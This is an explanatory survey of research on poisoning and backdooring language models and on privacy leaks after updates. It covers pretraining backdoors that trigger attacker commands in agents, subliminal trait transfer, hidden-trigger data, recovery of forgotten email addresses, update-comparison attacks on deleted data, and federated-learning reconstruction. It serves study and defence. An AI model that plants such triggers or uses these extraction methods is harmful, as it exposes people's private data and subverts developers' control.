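In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that type commands into a computer. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text and taught the model to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. All later training was clean. An attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts worked. With the more effective of two types of trigger, the success rate in the model with 4 billion weights was 92.0% after instruction training, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7%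 after reinforcement learning. The final rate was 51.9% in the model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% in the one with 0.6 billion. With the other type of trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5%. Poisoned and clean models scored about the same on general benchmarks.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They poisoned the data to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference for the favoured company by 18.6 percentage points in a model with 65 million weights and by 19.0 points in one with 1.3 billion. After clean instruction training, 7.4 points of this increase remained in the small model and only 2.6 in the large one.

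Both trends could be real. Clean training does little to correct a backdoor, which stays inactive during that training, but it can correct a general bias because the bias affects ordinary answers. The persistent beliefs that Zhang and colleagues found fit this explanation less well, since they needed no trigger and survived in models larger than any that Graf and colleagues trained.

Longer training on clean data may help. Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that switched its output to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, but the rate varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists cannot tell how much clean training would be enough.

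### Forgetting a falsehood and recovering the fact

If the developer finds the corrupted documents, unlearning seems the obvious remedy. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between forgetting the false information and recovering the correct information. Suppose false documents have taught a model that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. If the model answers "France" after unlearning, it has forgotten the falsehood without recovering the fact, which would require it to answer "South Africa".

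To measure both, they collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, each pairing a person with a property such as place of birth. Llama-3 8B got 65.8% of them right. They then trained it on 3,000 passages containing false versions of the facts, each appearing about 60 times. False statements alone lowered accuracy only to 61.5%. When the passages also contained correct facts about other subjects, accuracy fell to as low as 44.5%.

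None of the three unlearning methods tested had access to the correct answers. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, raising the model's error on the false passages. The KL method pushes the model's predictions on those passages away from the corrupted model's. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the false text as an answer that people have rejected. The table shows results for a version of the model that scored 45.7% after corruption. The last three columns cover only questions that the model answered correctly before corruption and wrongly after it.

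| Method | Accuracy on all facts | Fact recovered | New wrong answer | Falsehood kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 35.3% | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |
| KL | 42.0% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| NPO | 63.4% | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |

Gradient ascent would score about 88% and NPO about 94% on a test that checked only whether the falsehood was gone. The two methods would look similar, even though gradient ascent left the model with less knowledge than it had before unlearning.

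The formulas suggest why. For each token of the false text, let $r$ be its probability in the new model divided by its probability in the corrupted one. NPO minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a setting. With $\beta = 1$, this is 1.39 at the start, 0.19 once the token is a tenth as likely, and 0.02 at a hundredth, so there is soon little left to gain. Gradient ascent gains another 2.3 from every tenfold reduction, without end, and keeps changing weights that other facts depend on. It also destroyed 32.1% of the correct answers that had survived the corruption, compared with 3.7% for NPO.

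Even NPO has limits. It recovered facts that the original model knew reliably, such as citizenship, more often than causes of death. A harder test replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the people, which introduced many kinds of errors. Accuracy on those five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%. RESTOR also starts with a model that had learned the truth before brief training on false data. If a falsehood was present throughout pretraining, the model may have no correct answer to recover.

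### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Unlearning and filtering both require someone to identify the bad data, but reading the data may not reveal which are bad. Cloud and colleagues called one such case subliminal learning. Their study is the source of the earlier finding that a model can become misaligned from number sequences. Hughes reports in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* that the study came out as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026.

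*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experimental design. The researchers prompt one model, the teacher, to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continues lists of numbers. They then fine-tune another model, the student, on the lists. The student sometimes starts to talk like a cat lover, even though the lists never mention cats.

Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student must share a base model, and so start from the same weights, for the trait to transfer. One plausible explanation is that the trait corresponds to small shifts in many weights, which slightly change the numbers that the teacher outputs. A student with the same starting weights can match those numbers most easily by shifting its weights similarly, so it acquires the trait too. A different model would need different shifts to match the same numbers.

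*Beyond Owls* (2026) supports the condition that the teacher and student must share a base model. A teacher trained to count letters answered general instructions, and a student from the same base model was trained on those answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose 16.8 percentage points above the base model's. A student from another model family scored 9.5% after training, compared with 9.8% before.

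The condition may not apply to every variant of the effect. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect that passed between different models and persisted despite 11 defences applied to the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the original effect is, tying it to LoRA, one method of fine-tuning.

A filter that checks only content can't reliably stop this kind of transfer. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), traits passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to it and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. A human reviewer would probably expect text that is negative about dolphins to lower the risk.

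Examining a suspicious file on its own can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 number lists generated by a teacher model that had been instructed to answer in German. The requests for these lists all contained the same first name. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists whose requests lacked that name, the model answered in German to 72.0% of questions containing the name and to none of the others. Training for just as long on the original lists alone did not have this effect.

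Their explanation is that the poisoned data always combine the number task with the name, so the model can't tell whether German goes with the task or the name. It mostly links German to the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, so only the name is left to explain the German. An auditor who trained a test model on the 5,000 lists would have found nothing wrong with them.

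Defences against subliminal learning are at an early stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and prevents the transfer of traits from teacher to student without harming performance on the intended task. The strength of the transfer varied widely in its experiments. With a summarising task, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, while a preference for giraffes never did. A defence tested on a single trait could therefore look more effective than it is.

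### Records, hashes and rollback

The content of data may not show whether they are corrupted, so a developer needs to know where they came from. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed provenance record that lets people add entries but not remove them. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the developer can use the record to find everything it delivered. If a model wrote the text, the record should name that model so that the developer can test the model directly for unwanted traits.

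The agencies also recommend cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. Suppose the code were just the sum of a word's letters, numbered from A = 1 to Z = 26. A supplier publishes a record giving the capital of Peru as CUSCO, with the check number 61 (3 + 21 + 19 + 3 + 15). A customer downloads the record, also gets 61, and concludes that nobody changed the answer on the way. But the capital of Peru is Lima. If someone corrects the record, the sum becomes 35 and the customer's software rejects the true version. Real hashes are much harder to fool than this sum, which any anagram would pass, but they can't check whether the data are true either.

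A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file, but an honest person can sign a file that contains false data. The guidance makes a similar point about content credentials, which are secured records of a file's origin and edits.

Some datasets are only lists of web links, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download. This is a serious problem, but users can detect the change if a hash of the original content is stored with each link.

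Frozen snapshots, dated copies that nobody edits afterwards, let a developer train on the same data it inspected, but they also preserve any falsehood that was online when the copy was made. Wikipedia's snapshots are taken at known times, and the agencies cite an estimate that attackers could time false edits to affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. The agencies suggest copying pages in random order or freezing edits long enough for review. Graf and colleagues propose comparing successive snapshots and treating newly added comments as riskier.

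Screening can remove gibberish, duplicates and statistical outliers. It is easier when developers know what to look for, as they must to use ForgetFilter and as they do when filtering out dangerous knowledge. A well-written false claim is much harder to catch, and the agencies call filtering at web scale a best-effort activity.

Developers can also limit how much any one source contributes. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the limit should be a count rather than a percentage. With 260 billion tokens of training data, a cap of 0.01% would allow 26 million tokens from one source, about 60 times as many as the 250 poisoned documents contained. A cap of 50 documents per source would force an attacker to use at least five sources to place that many. The agencies suggest a related rule for web data, which is to trust an item only if it appears on many different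 sites. Neither rule stops someone who can post on many sites.

If bad data get through, rollback is more dependable than unlearning. The developer returns to a checkpoint from before the update and retrains without the bad data. The methods in RESTOR try to approximate that clean checkpoint. Rollback takes little compute after a small fine-tuning run, if the developer kept the checkpoint and can identify the bad update from the records. After pretraining, it can take almost as much compute as starting again, because bad documents scattered at random through the text affect the model from early on. Rollback also doesn't fix copies that other people have downloaded or models that other developers have trained on the corrupted model's answers.

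## Can an update bring back private data the model had stopped revealing?

Suppose a tester asks a model for someone's email address a hundred times and never gets it. The address may never have been in the training data. The model may have learned it early and lost it while training on other things. Or the model may still be able to produce it but decline to. The tester can't tell these cases apart from the model's answers. An update has nothing to bring back in the first case, but it might bring back the address in the other two.

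Fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, so it can expose data the model had refused to reveal. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes how Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface and extracted pieces of New York Times articles. Forgotten data are a harder case, because we would normally expect new training to make a model forget more.

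### Restoring forgotten addresses

In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) were the first to show that fine-tuning can restore personal data that a model seems to have forgotten. They trained GPT-2 models on texts containing personal details, then on Wikipedia articles until the models hardly ever gave the details correctly. They then fine-tuned the models on a few of the original details and asked about the rest. The table shows how many of the remaining details the largest model (about 1.5 billion weights) got right.

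| Personal detail | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses in the Enron corpus | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| The same, without Enron's own addresses | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Locations in European court judgments | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Social security numbers in a privacy dataset | 0.06% | 2.08% |

The Enron corpus contains about 500,000 emails from Enron employees, which a US regulator made public. Many of the addresses are the person's name followed by "@enron.com", so the first row may largely show that the model had learned the pattern. The other rows are better evidence of recall. They show increases of roughly 20 to 35 times, although the model still got most of the details wrong.

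Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, after which it gave 699 of 1,000 Enron addresses correctly. Known jailbreaks had made the model produce many addresses, but none were correct. Llama 2 7B gave no correct Enron addresses even after fine-tuning, probably because Meta had left the corpus out of its training data. The GPT-3.5 result is hard to interpret because the researchers had only indirect evidence that OpenAI had trained the model on these emails. They also had no version trained without the emails for comparison, so they couldn't tell how many of the 699 were guesses.

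To find out why fine-tuning can bring back private data, researchers compared the internal states of a small GPT-2 model before forgetting, after forgetting and after fine-tuning. Forgetting mainly changed the last layer and left most of the others similar. Fine-tuning on a few real details largely reversed that change, even for people not in the new data.

Chen and colleagues advise providers to screen customers' uploaded data for personal information. Screening would help against this method, which works best with real records from the original training data.

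### Recovery without real records

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, tested whether recovery requires genuine records. They took 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus and chose 100 as targets. They trained six models, with roughly 0.1 to 4 billion weights, on all the pairs and then on Wikipedia text, which reduced the number of target addresses the models revealed. They then fine-tuned each model on pairs it had generated itself. For comparison, they also fine-tuned five of the models on real pairs that were not among the targets.

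| Model | Targets recovered before | After training on generated pairs | After training on real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23% | 40.3% | 46.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42% | 63.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 55% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| OPT-1.3B | 21% | 30.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52% | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 53.3% | No comparable run |

The gains from generated pairs range from 6 to 21 percentage points. These gains alone would not prove that the models recalled anything, because fine-tuning might just have made the models better at guessing an address from a name. Guessing is a particular worry here because the researchers derived the names from the addresses.

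Their most important experiment addresses this objection. They trained a second GPT-2 Medium in the same way but left out the 100 targets, then attached the same fine-tuned add-on to both models. Recovery rose from 42% to 63% in the model that had seen the targets. In the other model it stayed at 13%, presumably from lucky guesses. If the add-on had only improved guessing, recovery should have risen in the second model too. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) proposes controlling for such cues in privacy tests more generally.

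In the main experiment, the generated pairs sometimes happened to include a target's true address, so the recovery might have come partly from training on a few correct answers. The team therefore repeated the experiment with names that appeared neither in the earlier training nor among the targets, and checked that the new data contained no target address. Recovery still rose from 42% to 57.3% in GPT-2 Medium and from 55% to 69.0% in GPT-2 Large.

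Fine-tuning on generated pairs does not always bring back the data. When the team paired invented names with random strings, GPT-2 Medium first learned 95% of the strings. After training on Wikipedia it reproduced only 1%, and fine-tuning on generated pairs did not raise that figure. A random account number may therefore be much safer from this method than an address that resembles its owner's name. The method also failed in an earlier version of the experiment, which excluded Enron's own addresses. Fine-tuning on real pairs in that version raised recovery from 46.0% to 80.7%, so the failure does not mean that the addresses were gone.

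Fine-tuning on generated pairs also failed to bring back data after explicit unlearning. Li and colleagues applied negative preference optimization, the method that did best at restoring facts in RESTOR, to GPT-2 Medium. Recovery was 71.0% after mild unlearning and 32.0% after strong unlearning, and the fine-tuning then changed these figures by at most 0.3 points. The test covered one model and one unlearning method, and other kinds of retraining may still bring unlearned data back.

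A provider can't rely on comparing uploads with a list of known private records, because generated pairs may not match any of them. It could still flag a file full of names and email addresses, which few customers have a good reason to train on. Withholding token probabilities would also make this method harder to use, because the experiments assumed access to them.

### Why unrelated data can help

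Li and colleagues use an inequality to show how training can make an address easier to recall when the address is not in the data. Let $g_T$ be the gradient of the model's error on the targets and $g_S$ the gradient of its error on the new data. After a training step of size $\eta$ on the new data, the error on the targets, $L_T$, changes by at most

$$\Delta L_T \leq -\eta\langle g_T,g_S\rangle + \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\lVert g_S\rVert^2$$

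The first term, familiar from the harmless list example, is negative when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The second term accounts for how the gradient of the target error may change during the step, and $\beta$ limits how fast it can change.

For a model with only two weights, let $g_T = (1,0)$, $g_S = (0.6,0.8)$, $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$. The product of the gradients is $1\cdot 0.6 + 0\cdot 0.8 = 0.6$, and the squared length of $g_S$ is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. This gives

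$$\Delta L_T \leq -0.5\cdot 0.6 + \frac{1\cdot 0.25}{2}\cdot 1 = -0.3 + 0.125 = -0.175$$

The target error falls by at least 0.175. If this is the average error per token on a single ten-token address, the probability of the whole address rises by a factor of at least $e^{1.75}$, or about 5.75. With $g_S = (0,1)$, the product would be zero and the upper limit on the change in error would be $+0.125$, so the error would not be guaranteed to fall.

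A lower error doesn't always lead to a correct answer. In an example from the paper, the right token's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.41, while a wrong token's rises from 0.35 to 0.45. The error on the right token has fallen, but a program that always chooses the most probable token now chooses the wrong one.

The inequality also applies to a model that has never seen the targets, so it can't explain why only the exposed model improved. Perhaps earlier training had brought many of the addresses close to being the most probable answer, and a small increase in their probability was then enough to put them first.

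### Updates with no personal data in them

Fine-tuning can have this effect even when its data does not resemble private records. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) studies three models with 8 to 671 billion weights. The models were trained on a factual task that contained no personal data, with rewards for answers that a program could verify. Afterwards, Enron addresses that they had memorized long before were easier to extract. The models produced none of a set of decoy addresses that they had never seen, which suggests that they were recalling the real addresses rather than inventing plausible ones.

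Screening uploads for personal data would not have stopped the models from revealing private data again, because the uploads contained none. The models also largely kept their reasoning ability and refusals, so the usual pre-release tests would have missed the change. The evidence is limited to exact matches of English email addresses from one American company.

Experiments with books suggest that commercial models can also recover text they normally withhold. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries of Haruki Murakami's novels into full passages. The models then reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, including single passages of over 460 words. In a smaller test on one novel, training on public-domain books by Virginia Woolf worked about as well, while training on machine-written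 stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data must overlap with the pretraining data to have this effect.

Their claim that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book is much weaker, because it includes every match of at least five words, pooled over 100 attempts for each excerpt. Cooper objects that such short matches can be coincidences or come from the plot summary in the prompt, and notes that researchers normally require about 37 words. In the tests across authors, only 5.6% of the words counted were in matches of 50 words or more. Cooper still accepts the longest passages as genuine extraction, and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of undiscovered memorization.

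### One person's data can expose another's

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that fine-tuning a model on some people's personal data can affect other people's privacy, although most customers who do this only want the model to learn about their own clients or patients. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text with Enron email addresses inserted, each only once. After every tenth of the training, they gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded which addresses it produced.

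The model did not reveal some addresses soon after training on them, but did so later, after training on other people's addresses. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization and found 177 cases. When they repeated the relevant stretch of training without any text that overlapped with these addresses, for example through a shared name, the model revealed only 10 of the 177. Training on data from a new customer called John may therefore make it easier to extract the address of a John from years ago.

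In a second experiment, they fine-tuned ten copies of the model, the first on a tenth of the addresses and each later copy on a tenth more than the one before. The copy trained on half of the addresses revealed 57, and the copy trained on all of them revealed 283. A model trained on more addresses has more to reveal, but the last copy also revealed more than seven times as many addresses from the first tenth as the first copy did.

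Removing data can also expose private information. The team deleted every address they had extracted and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data. The new model revealed addresses that the old one had not, and it took four rounds of deletion and retraining before the same prompts produced no more. Chance differences between training runs can't fully explain this, because models retrained on the unchanged data revealed fewer new addresses. The newly exposed addresses had been among the more probable ones from the start, so the old model was probably already close to revealing them.

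This complicates deletion requests, because retraining without the record is normally the safest way to meet one. Retraining protects the person who asked but may expose someone else's data. The provider would have to test records from the model's entire training history, including those that earlier tests failed to extract.

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on a small pathology dataset reduced the total amount of personal data a model leaked but increased its memorization of names. A provider that checked only the total would have missed this increase.

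### Sharing what the user has provided

An update can also change how a model handles private information it receives during a task. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Collapse* that fine-tuning can severely damage contextual privacy even when the training data contain no obvious privacy violations.

Their main test was PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which an AI agent has private information and must decide whether to share it. In one of them, a bank manager asks the agent to send his son insights on savings growth for a school project. The manager's notes include a customer's name and her balance of more than $500,000. An unmodified GPT-4.1 withheld this information, whereas a GPT-4o fine-tuned on emotional conversations would have sent it.

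For a controlled experiment, Goel and colleagues generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two replies meant to be equally useful. In the cautious reply, the assistant asks before using information from the user's other emails or files, while in the proactive reply it uses whatever seems relevant without asking. The table shows how often models withheld the information in PrivacyLens.

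| Model | Before fine-tuning | After cautious replies | After proactive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 91.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.5% | 82.0% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 79.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.2% | 82.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 65.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 62.0% | 24.6% |

The models had to choose between sharing and withholding, so random answers would score about 50%. A score of 5.6% means that GPT-4.1 had come to choose sharing almost every time. On a second benchmark, which tests whether a model brings up irrelevant private details from its memory of a user, the average relative drop was smaller, about 15%.

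It is debatable whether the proactive replies count as harmless data, because they were generated with an instruction to cross boundaries. The cautious replies weren't entirely safe either. The paper reports a loss of under 1.5% from them, but its table of scores shows a drop of 16 percentage points for GPT-4o.

The results for ordinary datasets are less dramatic but more relevant to a provider. They are relative drops on PrivacyLens, so 24.3% means that GPT-4o mini fell from about 84% to 64%.

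| Fine-tuning data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional situations | 24.3% | 20.4% |
| The same, with irrelevant demographic details about the user | 33.3% | 22.1% |
| Customer-support conversations | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables for debugging | 20.2% | 18.8% |

Training on school maths problems caused no measurable loss. The debugging code is the strangest case because it has nothing to do with people. Goel and colleagues suspect the models learned to treat all available information as something to display.

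Standard tests did not detect the problem. After training on the emotional or customer-support conversations, the models' scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, changed by at most 2%, and their scores on common-sense questions stayed level or improved. Measurements inside Llama 3 8B after proactive training fit this pattern. The internal difference between withholding and sharing private information had changed sharply in the late layers and reversed in the last one, while the corresponding difference for common-sense questions had hardly changed.

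A provider therefore can't assume that a customer's model still handles private information properly just because it still refuses the requests it should. The provider also needs to test the fine-tuned model for contextual privacy. Even that test may miss a backdoor like the one Goel and colleagues planted, which made models share far more private information when a trigger word appeared.

Changing the data helped only partly. The team removed the 10% of emotional conversations that pushed the model's internal states furthest from withholding, and GPT-4o mini's drop shrank from 24.3% to 14.9%. Replacing half of the proactive replies with cautious ones reduced its drop from 98.1% to 65.0%, but the model would still share the information in about seven out of ten scenarios.

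## Does an update give away the data it was made from?

An update can expose the new data it introduces as well as data from earlier training. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model on its internal emails and sells access to the result. A competitor can download the public model, give both models the same half-sentence and compare the probabilities of each possible next word. Most will hardly differ, but if the probability of an unannounced product's name has risen from one in a million to one in fifty, the name probably came from the emails. The competitor might miss it by looking at the fine-tuned model alone, because a dozen other words could still be more likely.

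### Comparing two versions

The first systematic study of this risk in language models was by Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*. They scored each phrase by how much more probable its words had become:

$$DS(t_1\dots t_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[P_{\text{new}}(t_i\mid t_{<i})-P_{\text{old}}(t_i\mid t_{<i})\right]$$

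Here $t_{<i}$ stands for the words before $t_i$. A five-word phrase can score at most 5, which happens when the new model gives every word probability 1 and the old model gives every word probability 0. The team planted five-word phrases in the new data and searched for the highest-scoring phrases. In most tests, the planted phrase scored highest. On a collection of Reddit comments, a phrase made of rare words scored about 3 even when it made up only a millionth of the training text.

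They also retrained a model on the Reddit comments plus messages from a newsgroup about the Middle East. Starting from the word "Turkey", the comparison ranked "Turkey searched an American plane" second, a phrase that appears six times in the newsgroup and never in the Reddit data. A search of the new model alone did not find it among the first 10,000 results. Some other high-scoring phrases appeared in neither dataset and only reflected the newsgroup's subject, so an outsider could not have told which phrases came from the data.

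Retraining from scratch with new public text added didn't reduce the leak. One planted phrase had a leakage score of 3.04 both with no added text and with as much as the original dataset contained. Training the updated model further on other text before releasing it lowered the score from 3.27 to 0.26. Showing users only the few most likely next words also reduced the leak. The models tested were tiny by current standards.

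Newer studies have found similar leaks in larger models. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) compared four models of 1 to 32 billion weights with versions that were each fine-tuned on one of five sets of documents full of invented facts, such as a false drug approval. They recovered at least two exact details, such as names or figures, in most of the 20 cases, using only the output probabilities. They also repeatedly found the name Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert whom the model that wrote the documents had put into all five sets. Each set covered a single subject, which makes recovery easier than it would be for a company's mixed files.

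*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) tested that limitation by diluting the fine-tuning data with up to twice as much ordinary text. The comparison still revealed the subject, even when the models were given unrelated text, because training on baking documents makes words like "cake" slightly more likely everywhere. The method recovers the topics of the training data but not its text, and the paper presents it as a tool for auditors. A customer could use it to check whether a supplier's model had learned something undisclosed.

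Access to the weights can make the comparison more precise. Some editing methods change a weight matrix by adding a product of two vectors, one of which depends on the subject of the edited fact. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used this dependence to identify over 99% of the edited subjects in one test on Llama3-8B-Instruct. The method required the weights from before and after the edit and a list of candidates that included the correct subjects. If a developer edits a model to remove Alice's phone number, an attacker who meets these conditions may therefore be able to identify Alice from the edit and get her number from the earlier model.

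### The paradox of deletion

Deleting a record also leaves two versions of the model to compare, one from before the deletion and one from after. Zanella-Béguelin's team had already asked whether deletion is always in a person's interest, since it may draw attention to the data they want removed. This concern applies even to exact unlearning, in which the developer retrains the model without the record.

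In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on a dataset, then fine-tuned the original models again with a tenth of the data left out. They assumed an attacker who knew the first half of each deleted passage, or the question in a question-and-answer pair, and wanted the rest. The table shows how often the attacker got the rest exactly right with access to the later model, the earlier model or both.

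| Deleted data | Model | Later model only | Earlier model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News articles | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Biographies of invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Biographies of invented authors | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biology papers | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

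The later model helps recover a deleted passage even though it was not trained on it. Suppose the earlier model continues a patient's record with "diabetes" at a probability of 0.35 and "asthma" at 0.30, and the most likely continuation is wrong. In the later model, "diabetes" is still at 0.35 but "asthma" has dropped to 0.05, which suggests that the deleted record contained "asthma". In a test with 1,000 synthetic medical records, having both models raised exact recovery from 14% to 21%.

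Deletion still protected people from attackers who had only the later model, since they recovered almost nothing. The extra danger comes from people who kept the earlier version, such as a downloaded open-weight model, or its saved probabilities. Hiding one deletion among many may not help much, since Wu and colleagues found that the size of the deleted set made little difference. Retraining with unrelated data ten times the size of the deleted set reduced recovery only slightly.

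People who request a deletion may also be able to infer more than others about whose data remain in the training set. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) argues that they can do this by comparing the versions of the model from before and after their request. With a longer series of versions, an outsider may even learn when a record entered and left the training data. Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to infer these dates in *Timing is Everything*, mainly for models that sort inputs into categories. They give the example of a user who asks a service about an illness for some months and later has those questions deleted. The two dates could reveal roughly when the person was ill.

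### Refusals that mark the missing data

An outsider can sometimes infer what data was removed without seeing the earlier version of the model. Several unlearning methods train a model to refuse questions about the removed data. If a clinic's assistant answers general questions about a patient but refuses to discuss whether they receive HIV treatment, the refusal suggests that information about such treatment was removed.

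Au and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, tested three unlearning methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They recovered 86.1%, 95.4% and 87.3% of the removed questions on three benchmarks. They needed only the model's written answers, not its probabilities, weights or earlier version. But they also assumed that the attacker had many questions about data that had stayed in the model. These questions also mentioned the people and companies in the removed data, so the attacker started with a list of names that included the right ones.

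A reconstructed question counted as correct if another language model judged that it had the same topic as a removed question. Even by that loose standard, only 58% to 68% of the reconstructed questions were correct. The incorrect ones could also cause harm, for example by wrongly linking someone to HIV treatment.

Tests that check only whether a model still gives the removed answers would miss this problem. After negative preference optimization on one benchmark, the models' answers had no words in common with the removed ones, yet Au and colleagues recovered 96.1% of the questions. Retraining a model without the records would not make it especially likely to refuse questions about them, so exact unlearning should avoid this leak. It is still vulnerable to attacks that compare the model before and after the update.

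### Training without sharing the texts

Federated training is meant to let several parties train one model without pooling their data. A hospital, for example, receives the current model, trains it on its own records and sends back only the weight changes. A central server averages the changes from all the hospitals, applies the average and sends out the new model for the next round.

The weight changes still depend on the records. Many language models store a row of numbers for each token they can read, and in some designs a training step changes only the rows of tokens that occurred in the text. Anyone who can see which rows changed can then tell which words the records contain, but not their order. If the server sees each participant's changes separately, it may be able to recover much more. *MineGrad* (2026) reports near-perfect reconstruction from the changes to LoRA add-ons, in tests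 with small text classifiers and 100 simulated users.

Averaging was supposed to protect participants from each other, because the contributions blur together. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that it may not. A participant knows its own contribution and can subtract it. Suppose the average change to one weight across five hospitals is 3, and one hospital's own change was 7. The other four must have averaged

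$$\frac{5\cdot 3-7}{4}=2$$

From this remainder, the curious participant reconstructs the sentences that stand out most and checks each against the weight changes. It then subtracts the confirmed sentences' contribution too, which makes the rest easier to reconstruct. In one test with 128 film-review sentences from four other participants, the first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly, and repeated subtraction brought the total to 100.

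These results hold under fairly narrow conditions:

- Participants trained all the weights, and the server took a plain average.
- The models were Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, which share a particular internal design. A reduced version of the method worked on other designs, but with more false sentences.
- The texts were short. With four participants and eight emails each, recovery was complete up to 48 tokens per email but dropped sharply at 96, where a third of the sentences it produced were wrong.
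- Recovery approached zero as the total amount of text grew large relative to the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token.

The paper does not name any real system that the method has broken. A phone keyboard that averages thousands of users' changes in each round is far from these conditions. A few hospitals fine-tuning a model on short notes would be much closer. Encrypting each hospital's contribution so that the server sees only the average would not stop a curious participant, because the method works from the average. Switching to LoRA would rule out this version of the method, but the *MineGrad* results show that add-ons can leak data too. *TIGER* (2026) notes that larger batches and rounded or noisy weight changes make many existing reconstruction methods less practical.

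Shrikanth and colleagues also tried two defences on the test with 128 sentences. Limiting the size of the weight changes left recovery at 100, while adding random noise reduced it to zero at every noise level they tried.

### Differential privacy

That experiment shows only that noise defeated one method. Differential privacy goes further and limits what any method can learn about a single record, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $F$ be a training program that makes some random choices. The program is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $O$ of possible trained models,

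$$\Pr[F(D)\in O]\leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[F(D')\in O]+\delta$$

This means that adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. At $\varepsilon=2$, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. If a test for Maria's record gives a false positive on 1% of models trained without the record, it can give a correct positive on at most about 7.4% of models trained with it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that her record was included could be at most 88% sure after seeing the model.

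The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient for each.
2. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit $L$.
3. Add up the gradients, and add random noise in proportion to $L$.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the weights against the result.
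5. Record how much privacy the step has used up.

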